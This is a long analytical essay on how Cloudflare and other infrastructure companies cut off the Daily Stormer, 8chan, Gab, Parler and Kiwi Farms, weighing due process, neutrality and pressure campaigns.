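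The two accounts can both be true. Prince told Gizmodo the same day that the site had been "bragging on their bulletin boards" about Cloudflare being one of them, which may well have put him in a bad mood. He also said that he could not hold a public discussion about who should police content while people were calling his company Nazis. But the public version makes a personal decision look more like the result of a policy. In both texts, PrinceAppears to give a reason concerning Cloudflare's reputation. He did not name a rule that the site had broken or accuse it of inciting violence, as GoDaddy and Tucows had. He might have kept the site's operators as customers that week if they had not boasted about Cloudflare.

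The email is the better guide to how Prince decided, although he had a reason to use the word "arbitrary". He wanted to show that one executive could remove a site on a whim, and wrote that "no one should have that power". Some months later he gave the news site Ars Technica a third account, in which Cloudflare had little choice. He was determined not to do it again, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Cloudflare's CEO Has a Plan To Never Censor Hate Speech Again*.

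### Who should decide what stays online

Prince used most of the blog post to argue that companies like his should not make such decisions. He listed 14 kinds of participant involved in getting a web page to a reader, including authors, hosts, registrars, browsers and search engines. Any of them could restrict content, and he thought each kind should follow different rules. He had long argued that a proxy was the wrong place to restrict content, but admitted that this argument had weakened as attacks grew more powerful.

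The first requests for Cloudflare to drop the Daily Stormer came from hackers, who told it to stop protecting the site so that they could knock it offline. If a proxy agrees to such a request, hackers who answer to nobody in effect decide what the public may read. Prince called this vigilante justice, and it was central to his case. His objection is a good one, but it also applies to his own decision, because dropping the site gave the hackers what they had asked for.

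Prince also worried that so few companies could offer the protection. Cloudflare handled about 10 per cent of internet requests at the time, and he thought that anyone who wanted to publish might soon need a giant network such as Cloudflare's, Google's or Amazon's. Without an agreed framework, a handful of firms would then largely decide what could be online.

Prince based his answer on due process more than on free speech. He believed in strong protection for speech but called it "a very American idea", while he thought almost every country accepted some form of due process. At its most basic, he wrote, due process means that people can know the rules of a system before they take part in it. He concluded that legislators, courts and law enforcement had the legitimacy to restrict content and that companies did not. This position lets a company with customers around the world follow local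 law without defending American views about speech.

The Daily Stormer decision failed Prince's own test because, although Cloudflare announced it publicly, nobody could have learned in advance that a customer would lose service for claiming the company as an ally. Due process in Prince's basic sense would also give dissidents little protection from a state that publishes a clear law against dissent and applies it consistently. Prince admitted that he did not know the right framework and asked for a discussion of one.

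### The statement about political pressure

Cloudflare had published a transparency report twice a year since 2013. In each one, the company stated that it had "never terminated a customer or taken down content due to political pressure". It also listed three other things it had never done, which concerned encryption keys, police equipment on its network and feeds of customers' content.

Prince called these statements warrant canaries. A warrant canary is a company's public assurance that something has not happened, which the company withdraws if it stops being true. Companies usually use one to alert readers to a secret government order that they are not allowed to disclose. The statement on political pressure also worked as a defence against that pressure, because a company that has never given in can tell every government that it treats them all alike.

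After Prince dropped the Daily Stormer, it was debatable whether the statement was still true. Business Insider wrote that until that day Cloudflare had never dropped a customer because of political pressure, implying that it now had. The statement was still true if "political pressure" means pressure from officials, since Prince mentioned none, but doubtful if it includes public anger at a political site. Prince wrote that Cloudflare would have a long internal debate about whether to remove the statement.

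He was more definite that it would now be "a little bit harder" for Cloudflare to argue against a government that pressed it to take down a site. This is plausible even if no official was involved in the decision. Before August 2017 Cloudflare could say that it left decisions about content to the law, but afterwards an official could reply that it had made an exception for the Daily Stormer and ask for another.

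### Namecheap and the national domains

The Daily Stormer spent the following months moving from one address to another. The table lists the companies that stopped providing it with an address or hosting in the weeks after Google's cancellation. Most of the services lasted only a few days, and the reports generally do not mention a notice period.

| Address | When it ended | Who withdrew service | Reported reason |
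|---|---|---|---|
| .wang | By 16 August | 101 Domain, registrar | None reported |
| .ru | About 17 August | RU-CENTER, registrar | Request from Russia's media regulator |
| .lol | 20 August | Namecheap, registrar | Incitement to violence |
| punishedstormer.com | About 24 August | DreamHost, host | Breach of its terms of service |
| .al (Albania) | Around the end of August | Host.al, registrar | Breach of its content rules |
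| .at (Austria) | September | nic.at, registry | Complaints from local politicians |
| .is (Iceland) | September | ISNIC, registry | Anglin's refusal to give his address |

Namecheap's decision is the best documented. The site registered dailystormer.lol there on Friday 18 August, and some customers threatened to leave, according to TechSpot's *Another web hosting provider drops The Daily Stormer*. By Sunday Namecheap had ended the service. In *Inciting Violence vs Freedom of Speech* (2017), Namecheap's chief executive, Richard Kirkendall, wrote that he had examined the site carefully and found one sentence sufficient grounds for the decision by itself. In that sentence, the site stated that white men, pride and organisation together equalled Jews "being stuffed into ovens".

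Kirkendall argued that this was incitement and so was not protected speech. A US court would probably have disagreed, because speech normally counts as incitement only if it is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. Kirkendall also borrowed his test, "I know it when I see it", from a judge's opinion in an obscenity case. He presented Namecheap's decision as if the law had settled the matter, but the company could end a contract even if the speech was protected.

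Kirkendall was franker in another statement, which EFF quoted. Like Prince, he questioned the power he had used, doubting that a registrar should make such a decision. He said a registrar should ideally stay neutral whatever the public thought, but that this "cannot happen in reality".

Officials did intervene in Russia and Austria. The Russian regulator, Roskomnadzor, asked for the .ru name to be removed a day after the site began to use it, and Austria's registry acted after politicians complained. Both governments had more influence over a company in their own country than they would have had over GoDaddy. Iceland's registry relied on a standard condition that every customer disclose an address. This cut-off came closest to Prince's idea of due process, because Anglin could have known the rule beforehand and kept the name by complying.

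DreamHost's case supports Prince's warning about attackers. When the site appeared there on 24 August, DDoS attacks disrupted service for the company's other customers. DreamHost cancelled the account within hours. It said it had expelled the site years earlier and that the operators had returned through an automated sign-up.

The site then used more addresses, including one in Hong Kong and one under .cat, an ending reserved for Catalan language and culture. In February 2018 it registered a .name address through Eranet, a company based in China. BitMitigate, a small competitor Nick Lim had started in 2017, took over Cloudflare's role. Lim called the Daily Stormer stupid but said he believed in free expression. Prince acknowledged in 2019 that the site had soon come back.

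BitMitigate carried the site for free. Epik, a registrar that bought BitMitigate in 2019, ended the free plans that August. The Daily Stormer did not take a paid plan, so it lost its main way of reaching readers. Epik's chief executive, Rob Monster, said the site "never paid us a penny", according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Daily Stormer Website Goes Dark Amid Chaos* (2019). Anglin found another way to keep the site online, but announced in March 2026 that it would close.

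### EFF's objection and the case for refusing service

EFF published its objection, *Fighting Neo-Nazis and the Future of Free Expression*, on 17 August 2017, the day after Cloudflare acted. It accepted that the companies had a legal right to drop the site but called their decisions dangerous. It quoted Prince's remark that no one should have such power and added, "We agree." EFF warned that others would soon use any tactic aimed at neo-Nazis against people with better causes, and pointed out that some politicians and campaigners already wanted to classify Black Lives Matter as a hate group.

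EFF objected most strongly to suspending domain names, because a suspension also blocks material that nobody has complained about. Business Insider's *Internet rights group slams Google and GoDaddy's 'dangerous' decision* reported that EFF also feared every government would consider itself at least as entitled to demand a suspension once registrars agreed to judge content. EFF said that companies that host content and want to enforce rules about it should at least adopt procedures that catch mistakes.

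EFF later backed up its warning with cases it had worked on over the previous decade. Shell had sent a takedown notice to the internet provider of the activist group Oil Change International, and the provider removed the group's campaign site. A spoof newspaper that mocked the diamond firm De Beers went offline after threats to another company. The Swiss bank Julius Baer pressed the registrar for wikileaks.org to lock the name after WikiLeaks published documents about the bank. A court confirmed the lock, then lifted it after EFF and others objected.

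These cases show that infrastructure firms often give in to powerful complainants without examining their complaints closely. They also weaken the claim that the Daily Stormer set a precedent, because companies such as Shell were using the tactic successfully years before Charlottesville. The Julius Baer case supports Prince's preference for courts. The judge's first order was wrong, but WikiLeaks' defenders could contest it in court and the judge reversed it, while Anglin had no comparable way to challenge Google.

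Competition between registrars offers websites some protection, but not enough for the Daily Stormer. According to EFF, the Internet Governance Project, an academic research group, studied the terms of more than 2,300 registrars. About 59 per cent, covering roughly 62 per cent of the market, had a clause against morally objectionable use or something equivalent. The researchers expected competition to restrain arbitrary decisions. A less notorious site could probably register with one of the remaining companies. The Daily Stormer attracted so much publicity that even Namecheap, a registrar known for defending free speech, dropped it within days.

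One argument for the companies is that they are free to refuse neo-Nazis as customers, much as a printer might turn down a pamphlet. Justia Verdict (2017) concluded that the Daily Stormer had little chance of overturning the companies' contract terms as unfair and that a court would immediately dismiss a First Amendment claim. Some anti-racism campaigners denied that the dispute was about speech. Malkia Cyril, who directed the Center for Media Justice in Oakland, said it was about the violence that had killed a young woman. The ADL argues that fighting extremism online requires cooperation from companies such as Cloudflare, GoDaddy and Google, as well as better moderation by social networks.

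Staying neutral is also a choice, and it can harm other people. Cloudflare used to forward complaints about a site to the site's operators, along with the complainant's contact details. It treated the Daily Stormer like any other customer, so people who reported the site had their details sent to neo-Nazis and risked harassment, according to Gizmodo. Cloudflare changed the practice earlier in 2017 after public criticism.

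Waiting for a court also has drawbacks. In April 2017 Tanya Gersh, a Jewish woman in Montana, sued Anglin for organising a campaign of harassment against her. She won a $14 million judgment in August 2019, after Anglin failed to appear. Gersh received a fair hearing, but the case took more than two years, and the site published for most of that time.

EFF's objection is stronger against Google than against GoDaddy, because Google did not need to keep the domain name to stop serving the site. A registrar that wants nothing to do with a neo-Nazi site can give notice and release the name, as GoDaddy did.

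## 8chan, Gab and Parler lose their providers, 2018 to 2021

Two years after he dropped the Daily Stormer, Matthew Prince ended Cloudflare's service to the message board 8chan. This time he published a test for deciding which customers to drop. Within a day, a company that had no contract with 8chan helped take it offline.

Fredrick Brennan started 8chan in 2013 for people who found another anonymous board, 4chan, too strictly moderated. By 2019 Jim Watkins owned the site, his son Ron ran it, and it had about 15 million visitors a month, according to WHYY's *‘Uniquely lawless’*. In March that year a man posted a manifesto there before killing 51 people at mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. In April the suspect in a fatal shooting at a synagogue in Poway, California, also posted a manifesto there beforehand. On 3 August a gunman fatally shot 23 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, minutes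 after his manifesto appeared on 8chan.

### Cloudflare changes its mind in an afternoon

When reporters asked Cloudflare on Sunday whether it would keep 8chan as a customer, the company said it would, because it stayed out of decisions about content, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (2019). Its general counsel, Douglas Kramer, spent much of the afternoon repeating this to news outlets, saying, "We're largely a neutral utility service." He told BuzzFeed News that "scratching an itch in a situation like this is very problematic".

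Prince was less sure. In the early afternoon he told Kevin Roose of *The New York Times*, whose report the NZ Herald reprinted, that a ban "would make our lives a lot easier" but would make it harder for the police to watch violent extremists, because Cloudflare could pass information to investigators. Some of his employees thought a ban was a moral imperative, while others feared it would lead to wider censorship. Hours later Prince called Roose back and said he had decided to cut off the site. The termination took effect at midnight Pacific time that night.

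Groups that monitor extremism wanted 8chan closed, and a researcher at the Southern Poverty Law Center said mainstream companies had a responsibility to get such content off their systems (Newcomb, 2019, *Why Hate Site 8chan Is So Hard to Knock Offline*). Brennan, who had cut ties with 8chan, gave interviews that Sunday and said, "Shut the site down" (Savov, 2019, *'Cesspool of Hate'*). Neither article mentions a request from an official.

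Prince told Roose that 8chan had ignored complaints and sometimes used them against the people who complained. He also cited the mass murders connected to the site. All of this was already known when Kramer was telling reporters that 8chan could stay, so growing pressure is a likelier reason for the timing of the reversal than new evidence. ITPro's *For Cloudflare, is hate speech too profitable to give up?* reached the same conclusion, and pointed out that if Cloudflare kept extreme sites in order to monitor them for violence, it should have kept 8chan too.

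### The "lawless by design" test

Prince wrote in *Terminating Service for 8Chan* that Cloudflare reluctantly tolerated reprehensible content but drew the line at platforms that had shown they "directly inspire tragic events and are lawless by design". A site had to meet both conditions to lose its service.

This was a better reason than the one he gave in 2017, when he objected to the Daily Stormer's claim that Cloudflare was an ally. The 2019 test concerned a customer's conduct, so the operators of other forums could read it and start to moderate. Cloudflare announced the test and the termination together, so 8chan had no chance to change its moderation first.

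Prince called 8chan "lawless" because he thought it revelled in violating the spirit of the law, though he conceded that its refusal to moderate might not have broken "the letter of the law". He told the technology newsletter Stratechery, in *A Framework for Moderation*, that three mass shooters had drawn on the site and credited it, and that the site had done nothing about this and had even promoted it. He distinguished 8chan on those grounds from Facebook, where the Christchurch gunman had broadcast his attack live. 8chan indirectly disputed the charge of lawlessness. It said on Twitter that losing Cloudflare would disrupt its email and might delay its replies to law enforcement requests, which implies that it normally answered them.

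Another company would struggle to apply the test consistently. It could count the attackers who had posted on a site, but it would also have to judge whether the site had inspired them and whether its operators had meant to avoid all responsibility. On the Monday after the shooting, Rob Monster of the registrar Epik said of the same forum that "the Chans are not lawless", though he added that he did not yet know much about them.

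It is also unclear how consistently Cloudflare applied the test. According to the Counter Extremism Project's *Cloudflare, Tucows Under Scrutiny After El Paso Terror Attack*, Cloudflare still served the neo-Nazi forum Fascist Forge and Siege Culture, a site devoted to a neo-Nazi book that the group had linked to 21 extremists. The group had warned Cloudflare about Siege Culture eight days before the El Paso attack. Its director, David Ibsen, asked why companies should remove such material after a mass murder but not before one. Prince's test is hard to defend against this criticism, because a site fails it only after people have died.

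Prince told Roose about a different danger. A repressive government in the Middle East might cite 8chan when it asked Cloudflare to stop protecting an LGBT group, since promoting homosexuality could be "lawless" there. In a later interview with the law professor Eric Goldman, *Matthew Prince with Eric Goldman*, he set out an order of responsibility that would limit such requests. He said the person who posts something should answer for it first, then the platform, then the host, and only then a network such as Cloudflare, and that a registrar should almost never act. This rule is easier to follow than the 2019 test because a company can check whether anyone closer to the content has tried to deal with it. But it does not define what is bad enough to require action.

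Prince acknowledged that the decision would achieve little. He wrote that removing 8chan "takes heat off of us" but did nothing about why people turn to hate or commit mass shootings. He expected the site to find another provider, as the Daily Stormer had, so the move would "almost certainly not even remove 8chan from the Internet". Stratechery still considered the move worthwhile, because fewer casual visitors, who might become committed there, come to a forum that is harder to find.

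Prince also suggested in the post that the law might need new remedies for platforms that ignore it, which could mean having companies further from the content enforce it. He still wanted lawmakers to set the rules, as he had in 2017, but he was now more willing for companies like his to enforce them.

### What Cloudflare told investors

Cloudflare was about to go public, and critics on Twitter suggested that this was why it had dropped 8chan. Cloudflare published its registration papers on 15 August, 11 days after the decision, and warned in them that customers' activities could have "significant adverse political, business, and reputational consequences", according to CRN's *Cloudflare, At Center Of 8Chan Controversy, Files To Go Public*. The company knew of potential customers who had declined to sign up partly because of the sites it served.

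The next part of the warning weakens the critics' theory. Cloudflare said that banning customers could also damage its brand, and that other potential customers had stayed away because it had banned the Daily Stormer and 8chan. Robertson's *Cloudflare filings say sites like 8chan and the Daily Stormer are business risks* called this a double bind. GoDaddy had given investors a similar but more general warning that named no sites.

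It is unclear from the papers which loss was larger. An earlier draft already contained much of this language, with the Daily Stormer as its only example, so Cloudflare had recognised the problem before the 8chan crisis. The share sale gave executives a strong reason to want the story to end quickly, though nobody has shown that it determined Cloudflare's decision.

Prince later told Goldman that one large customer had threatened to leave if Cloudflare kept the Daily Stormer, and that this was among the final reasons for dropping it. Neither of his 2017 explanations had mentioned that customer. Almost all the other large customers who called him, including banks and online retailers, asked how they could be sure Cloudflare would never drop them too.

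### The supplier's supplier

8chan's registrar was Tucows, which had withdrawn its privacy service from the Daily Stormer in 2017. Graeme Bunton, Tucows's manager of public policy, told NPR that the company was still discussing the domain name with law enforcement when 8chan moved it to Epik late on Sunday or early on Monday, though some reports said Tucows had dropped the forum too. "We are certainly not at all sad to have them off our platform," he said. By November Tucows was the registrar for the forum's new address.

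Epik also owned BitMitigate, the small competitor that had replaced Cloudflare for the Daily Stormer, and 8chan announced that BitMitigate would now protect it. 8chan went offline on Monday while it prepared to move. According to Brennan, its own administrators took it offline by changing its DNS record.

BitMitigate did not own all the equipment it needed, so it rented capacity from Voxility, a network company based in London. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, was among those who pointed this out on Twitter, and Voxility soon stopped serving Epik and BitMitigate altogether. Maria Sirbu, a Voxility vice-president, said somebody had to decide where free speech ended and that "today it had to be us" (Associated Press, *Online providers knock 8chan offline as a result of mass shooting*, 2019).

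Two weeks earlier, Voxility had told the Daily Stormer that the site had broken its abuse rules, cut it off for a day and restored service once the objectionable content was gone. After the El Paso shooting, Voxility removed the whole reseller, as Sirbu confirmed in Vice's *The Far Right’s Internet Protector Goes Down After Taking In 8chan*. That took the Daily Stormer offline as well, and Stamos reported that Epik's own corporate systems had gone down.

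According to Epik's press release, which OnlineDomain (2019) published in full, Epik accepted 8chan's domain names on Monday morning before deciding whether to protect the site against attacks. Epik said that its supplier withdrew "with immediate effect" after 8chan named Epik as its new provider, and that BitMitigate stopped working for a time. On Tuesday Epik announced that it would not protect 8chan because the forum did too little to enforce its own rules and might radicalise people into violence.

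A day after Monster said that 8chan did not seem lawless, Epik refused to serve it on other grounds. Losing its supplier probably influenced the decision, because keeping 8chan would have put BitMitigate's other customers at risk again. Campaigners had gone to the supplier and so affected a company that advertised its resistance to pressure.

### The return as 8kun

Brennan used the same method for the next three months. He looked for the providers where 8chan's owners were testing a new version of the site, emailed each one and then told his Twitter followers how to help. According to The Daily Dot, he wanted to force the site onto "bulletproof" hosts, which ignore complaints and charge more to cover police raids and lawyers. He did not expect to close 8chan for good, but he thought he had delayed its return by more than a month.

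8chan came back on Saturday 2 November 2019 as 8kun, a nearly identical site. The Russian host Selectel blocked it by the end of the day, after Brennan and others contacted the company. The site moved to another Russian company, VDSina, which at first referred complaints to Russia's internet regulator. VDSina then cut it off on Monday morning, soon after a reporter called, according to CBS News' *8chan sputters back to life with new name*. The site was online again about an hour later.

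By then its host was Media Land, a Russian business known for serving ransomware gangs and sellers of stolen credit cards, according to Vice's *8chan Is Back With a New Name*. This was the kind of host Brennan had predicted. VanwaTech, which BitMitigate's founder, Nick Lim, had set up in 2019, protected the forum against attacks. Macuk's *8chan back online under the name 8kun* (2019) reported that VanwaTech apparently aimed to keep the forum online without mainstream hosting and security firms. The owners also ran a copy on Tor.

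VanwaTech still needed another company to connect it to the internet. In late October 2020, 8kun went offline after a phone call to VanwaTech's only provider, then moved to a Russian host. In July 2022 the journalist Brian Krebs learned that VanwaTech was again relying on a single American company, Psychz Networks. He contacted Psychz on a Sunday, and by Tuesday it had removed VanwaTech from its network. 8kun and several similar sites went offline during a congressional hearing on the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, at which Jim Watkins appeared in a video. Watkins suspected a connection, but according to KrebsOnSecurity (2022) the timing was a coincidence. 8kun soon returned through another Russian host.

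Some of Krebs's readers accused him of censorship. He replied that private companies could choose their customers, and compared the case to McColo, a hosting company whose customers controlled most of the world's spam networks. In 2008 he had told McColo's two upstream providers what they were carrying, and both cut it off. Global spam fell by as much as 75 per cent overnight. The method was the same, but McColo's customers were committing a crime by running networks of hijacked computers, while much of what people posted on 8kun was legal in the United States.

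### Gab, Parler and a Texas tip site

Three other cut-offs in these years had different triggers but involved some of the same companies.

| Site and date | Trigger | Who withdrew, and notice | Stated ground | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab, October 2018 | A user killed 11 people at a Pittsburgh synagogue | GoDaddy, registrar: 24 hours | Content that encouraged violence | Epik |
| Parler, January 2021 | The attack on the US Capitol | Amazon, host: about a day | Failure to remove threats of violence | SkySilk, the following month |
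| Texas abortion tip site, September 2021 | A new state law against abortion | GoDaddy: 24 hours | Collection of personal information without consent | Epik, briefly |

Gab is a social network with few rules against hate speech. The Pittsburgh gunman posted there moments before his attack. Gab's host and payment processors also left, and it was offline for about a week before it returned with Epik as its registrar. Microsoft had warned Gab about its content earlier in 2018, while hosting the site. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later told Stratechery that a host should ask whether a customer has a reasonable moderation system rather than judge single posts. If the customer refuses, he thought the host should give it time to move, rather than call at noon and give it two hours.

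Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, lost its hosting from Amazon and its place in Apple's and Google's app stores within a few days. Amazon said in a court filing that it had repeatedly told Parler since November 2020 to remove violent content, and had reviewed Parler's plan for doing so. Amazon concluded that Parler was unwilling and unable to remove posts that planned the rape, torture and assassination of named people.

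Prince noticed the resemblance to his own test but doubted that Parler met it. He asked whether the network was completely lawless or "just over their skis in terms of content moderation". He also thought the companies that acted that January had given in to pressure, mainly from their own staff. The payment firm Stripe kept Parler as a customer. Its chief executive, Patrick Collison, said nobody could have known immediately how much Parler was to blame. Stratechery argued that if Amazon found Parler unacceptable, it should have acted sooner. That seems right, because after two months of warnings Amazon gave Parler only a day's notice, which left it little time to move.

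Parler sued Amazon for breach of contract and for conspiring with Twitter, a Parler competitor that also used Amazon's services. It argued that the contract gave it 30 days to correct any breach. On 21 January 2021 Judge Barbara Rothstein, of the federal court in Seattle, refused to order Amazon to restore the service while the case continued. She found that Parler had offered very little evidence of a conspiracy, and that the contract also allowed Amazon to suspend a customer immediately. WikiLeaks' processor in Iceland had no such term to rely on. Parler later dropped the federal case and sued in a state court.

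The Texas site belonged to Texas Right to Life, an anti-abortion group. A state law that took effect on 1 September 2021 banned most abortions after about six weeks of pregnancy and allowed private citizens to sue anyone who helped a woman get one. The group used the site to collect anonymous tips about people who might have broken the law. Opponents submitted many false reports and urged GoDaddy to drop the site.

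GoDaddy relied on a published rule against collecting information about people without their consent, which the site's purpose made hard to follow. It therefore did not need to judge whether the group had inspired violence or what its founders intended. The group moved the domain name to Epik, which found that the form broke its rules too, and the group stopped collecting tips through the site.

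## Cloudflare's reversal on Kiwi Farms, 2022

On 31 August 2022, Cloudflare said it should not withdraw protection from a site because of what people published there. Three days later, on 3 September, it blocked the harassment forum Kiwi Farms. In *Blocking Kiwifarms*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that the policy still stood, that threats on the forum had created an emergency, and that the public campaign against the forum had not directly caused the block.

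Joshua Moon, a former administrator of 8chan, had founded Kiwi Farms almost ten years earlier. Its users collected and published private details about people they disliked, many of them transgender. According to Axios' *Campaign pushes Cloudflare to drop trans hate site* (2022), users often tried to convince a target that only suicide would end the abuse. By 2022 the forum depended on Cloudflare for its reverse proxy, its DNS and, since DreamHost's withdrawal the year before, its domain registration.

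### From a false police report to a campaign

On 5 August, police in London, Ontario, arrived with a search warrant at the home of Clara Sorrenti, a transgender activist who streamed as Keffals. Someone had sent city councillors a threatening email under her former name. It claimed she had committed murders and planned more, according to Vu and colleagues. Making a false report to send armed police to a victim's door is known as swatting. Sorrenti said the first thing she saw was an officer's gun pointed at her face, according to Platformer's *How Cloudflare got Kiwi Farms wrong*. She said police held her for eleven hours, and they released her without charge. She had warned them that somebody might try to swat her, according to CJR's *Cloudflare, Kiwi Farms, and the challenges of deplatforming* (2022). Vu and colleagues blame a forum member for the false report, but CJR wrote in September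 that the sender was still unknown.

Sorrenti moved to a hotel. In a tweet quoted in Information Age's *Cloudflare takes harassment forum offline*, she said forum users found the hotel by comparing the bedsheets in a photograph of her cat with those of local hotels. She later left Canada for Ireland.

On 22 August she launched a Twitter campaign, #DropKiwifarms, to make Cloudflare and other suppliers drop the forum. Vu and colleagues collected 11,076 tweets with that hashtag from 3,886 users. The tweets first peaked on 25 August, at nearly 900 that day. A large DDoS attack hit the forum on 23 August, and on 27 and 28 August it was unreachable because an internet provider discarded its traffic.

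According to Carpenter (2022), in *Cloudflare didn't want cybersecurity companies silencing speech*, US Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene also called on the government to take the forum down after police came to her home on a false report. She did not address Cloudflare, whereas Senator Lieberman had appealed to companies over WikiLeaks.

### The policy of 31 August

Prince wrote the policy statement with Alissa Starzak, Cloudflare's head of public policy. It did not mention Kiwi Farms, but it came nine days into the campaign and readers took it as Cloudflare's answer. Prince and Starzak divided the company's products into hosting, security services and core services such as DNS, with a different rule for each.

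Cloudflare may remove content it hosts for customers if it believes the content is illegal or harmful. This includes posts that disclose sensitive personal information or incite violence, so Kiwi Farms would have risked removal if Cloudflare had hosted it. Prince and Starzak reasoned that the organisation closest to the content can judge it best and remove it most narrowly. For example, if one shop on a large shopping platform breaks the rules, Cloudflare will not automatically cut off the whole platform.

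A reverse proxy has no such narrow remedy, because withdrawing its protection leaves the whole site open to attack. Prince and Starzak therefore treated a demand to drop a site as a demand to let others attack it. They compared dropping a site to a fire department ignoring fires in the homes of people with bad characters. They also compared Cloudflare to a telephone company, which does not cut off a customer for saying "awful, racist, bigoted things", and wrote that security services "most closely resemble Internet utilities". More than 20 per cent of the web used these services. Prince and Starzak expected that refusing some customers would eventually harm vulnerable groups most.

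Cloudflare was even more reluctant to block sites through core services such as DNS. It generally fights court orders to do so, because a DNS block takes effect worldwide, so the strictest country's law would apply to everyone.

Cloudflare would still refuse security services to organisations under sanctions, drop content that is illegal in the United States, and follow a foreign court's order within that court's country. Relying on the law did not make its decisions fully neutral. In 2018 it had dropped Switter, a network where sex workers met and vetted clients, and attributed the decision to its "attempts to understand" a new US law against online sex trafficking. EFF called that a pre-emptive refusal and noted that it received far less press attention than the Kiwi Farms case.

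The utility comparison also has problems. A telephone company normally has a legal duty to serve the public, while Cloudflare's terms let it drop a customer at its own discretion. Techdirt's *Everyone's Mad At Cloudflare; Is There Room For Principled Takes On Moderation?* praised most of the policy but said Cloudflare was too quick to call itself a utility, because that suggests a duty to carry everyone. The telephone example also concerns offensive speech, whereas Sorrenti complained that people were using the forum to find out where she slept. Prince and Starzak offered victims little beyond legislation and cooperation with the police.

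Prince and Starzak's most important argument concerned precedent. They said the removal of the Daily Stormer and 8chan had led to "a dramatic increase in authoritarian regimes" trying to make Cloudflare stop protecting human rights organisations. The regimes often quoted Cloudflare's own justification in their requests. Prince and Starzak did not say whether the company had complied with any of them.

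They gave no figures and named no government or target. Techdirt's author claimed to know that some of the governments are not usually considered authoritarian, but gave no details either. The claim is still plausible. Prince had warned in 2017 that it would become harder to refuse governments, and any official who wants a site removed can strengthen the request by quoting the company's own words. But Cloudflare's business was also growing, which would have brought more demands of every kind.

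Prince and Starzak concluded that Cloudflare should not have the power to end security services over content. They added that dropping two sites in the past did not mean "we were right when we did".

### The block three days later

From 3 September, visitors to kiwifarms.net saw a notice that cited "an imminent and emergency threat to human life". According to Murphy (2022), *Cloudflare blocks anti-trans site for "emergency threat to human life"*, Cloudflare appeared to have imposed the block as the site's DNS provider. Cloudflare was also the registrar and could have kept hold of the domain name, as Google did with dailystormer.com, but the forum was using the address again by the end of September.

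Prince called the decision "dangerous" and said Cloudflare was not comfortable with it. He wrote that specific, targeted threats had escalated over the previous 48 hours into a danger unlike any the company had seen from a customer. Cloudflare had spent two weeks reporting possible crimes to police in several countries, but the threat was growing faster than they could investigate. Prince said infrastructure firms needed a way to work quickly with the authorities in such an emergency, and that Cloudflare was deciding alone because none existed.

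He asked readers not to treat the block as a precedent. He also went further than the policy, saying that waiting for legal process would have been appropriate in every earlier case, including the Daily Stormer and 8chan.

Vu and colleagues write that most providers have found ways to work with the police when someone's life is in danger, but that these arrangements can be too slow. They also doubt that court orders would be faster. A regulator that had to assess the effect of each block and return to court for the next would need months to do what the companies did in hours.

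Prince expected Kiwi Farms to come back, and feared that its users might feel more isolated and lash out. That makes it less clear how the block would protect anyone, since a stalker who already has an address does not need the forum. The best argument for the block is that users were pooling small clues to track Sorrenti, and blocking the site would at least interrupt that.

### Testing Prince's denial

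Prince said Cloudflare was not acting "directly because of the pressure campaign". By his own account, the campaign was an indirect cause, because the forum's users responded to it by becoming more aggressive. "As Kiwi Farms has felt more threatened, they have reacted by being more threatening," he told *The Washington Post*, according to Engadget's *Cloudflare blocks trans harassment forum Kiwi Farms following escalation of 'targeted threats'*.

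Some of the timeline supports him. On 1 September Sorrenti reported that hackers had taken over her family's Uber accounts and that someone had posted their phone numbers and addresses online. A photograph taken outside the building where she was staying in Ireland also appeared. The campaign had first peaked on Twitter six days before the policy statement, and Cloudflare had still refused to act, so something other than the volume of tweets may have changed its mind between Wednesday and Saturday.

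Other dates suggest that Cloudflare looked closely at the forum only when campaigners made it do so. Prince wrote that the campaign had begun about two weeks earlier and that Cloudflare had been contacting police over the same period. Cloudflare had protected the forum for years, and DreamHost had dropped it in 2021 after a software developer whom the forum's users had harassed killed himself.

Nobody outside Cloudflare can check the threats. Carpenter observed that Prince did not say how many there were or what they involved, which left Prince open to the charge that he had simply given in. Techdirt found it hard to believe that the threats were new, because threats that could endanger lives appeared regularly on Kiwi Farms.

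There is less evidence of commercial pressure. Cloudflare's shares had fallen 14 per cent since late August, but the Nasdaq Composite index was also down 8 per cent and a fund of cybersecurity companies 9 per cent. Carpenter saw no widespread boycott by corporate customers.

Cloudflare's denial that it acted because of the campaign is believable in a narrow sense, since new threats were probably the immediate cause. But without the campaign, Cloudflare might not have been watching the site that week, and there might have been fewer threats.

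### What Moon, the campaigners and EFF said

Moon complained that Cloudflare had blocked the forum "without discussion" and that no police force had contacted him about a threat, BuzzFeed News reported. He had to guess which post had prompted the block, and *Cloudflare Blocks Kiwi Farms* (2022), a blog post that collected reactions, quotes his two candidates. One was the photograph from Ireland, which he said someone had posted on 4chan. The other was a post on Kiwi Farms that readers reported seven times. Its author deleted it after 14 minutes, two minutes after the campaign tweeted about it, and the forum banned him. Moon suspected that somebody had kept a dormant account to post it. He argued that Cloudflare was punishing a community with 16,000 daily sign-ins for the actions of one user, or of someone who was not on the site.

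If Moon is right, the threatening post disappeared faster than any police force could have acted. Information Age, however, attributes the photograph to a Kiwi Farms user. Moon's defence also covers only those two posts and ignores the weeks of tracking before them. But his complaint about procedure is a good one by Prince's own 2017 standard that people should be able to know the rules in advance. In its policy statement of 31 August, Cloudflare said that ending protection over despicable content was wrong, and it mentioned no exception for emergencies.

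The campaigners accepted Prince's explanation and still claimed victory. CBS News' *Cloudflare blocks forum Kiwi Farms due to increase in threats* quotes their statement, which repeated that the threats were outpacing the police and credited the "thousands of people" who had taken a stand. Their best argument is that Sorrenti had already gone to the police, who then raided her home because of a hoax, while the forum's suppliers could act within hours and were choosing to help it. That argument holds whatever finally made Cloudflare act.

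Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, thought that infrastructure firms should generally stay out of such decisions. But he argued that neutrality also suited Cloudflare by sparing it difficult judgements, and "arguably made it complicit" in the harassment. Alex Stamos, who had helped expose 8chan's network supplier in 2019, pointed out that Cloudflare's service hid the location of the forum's servers as well as stopping attacks, CJR reported.

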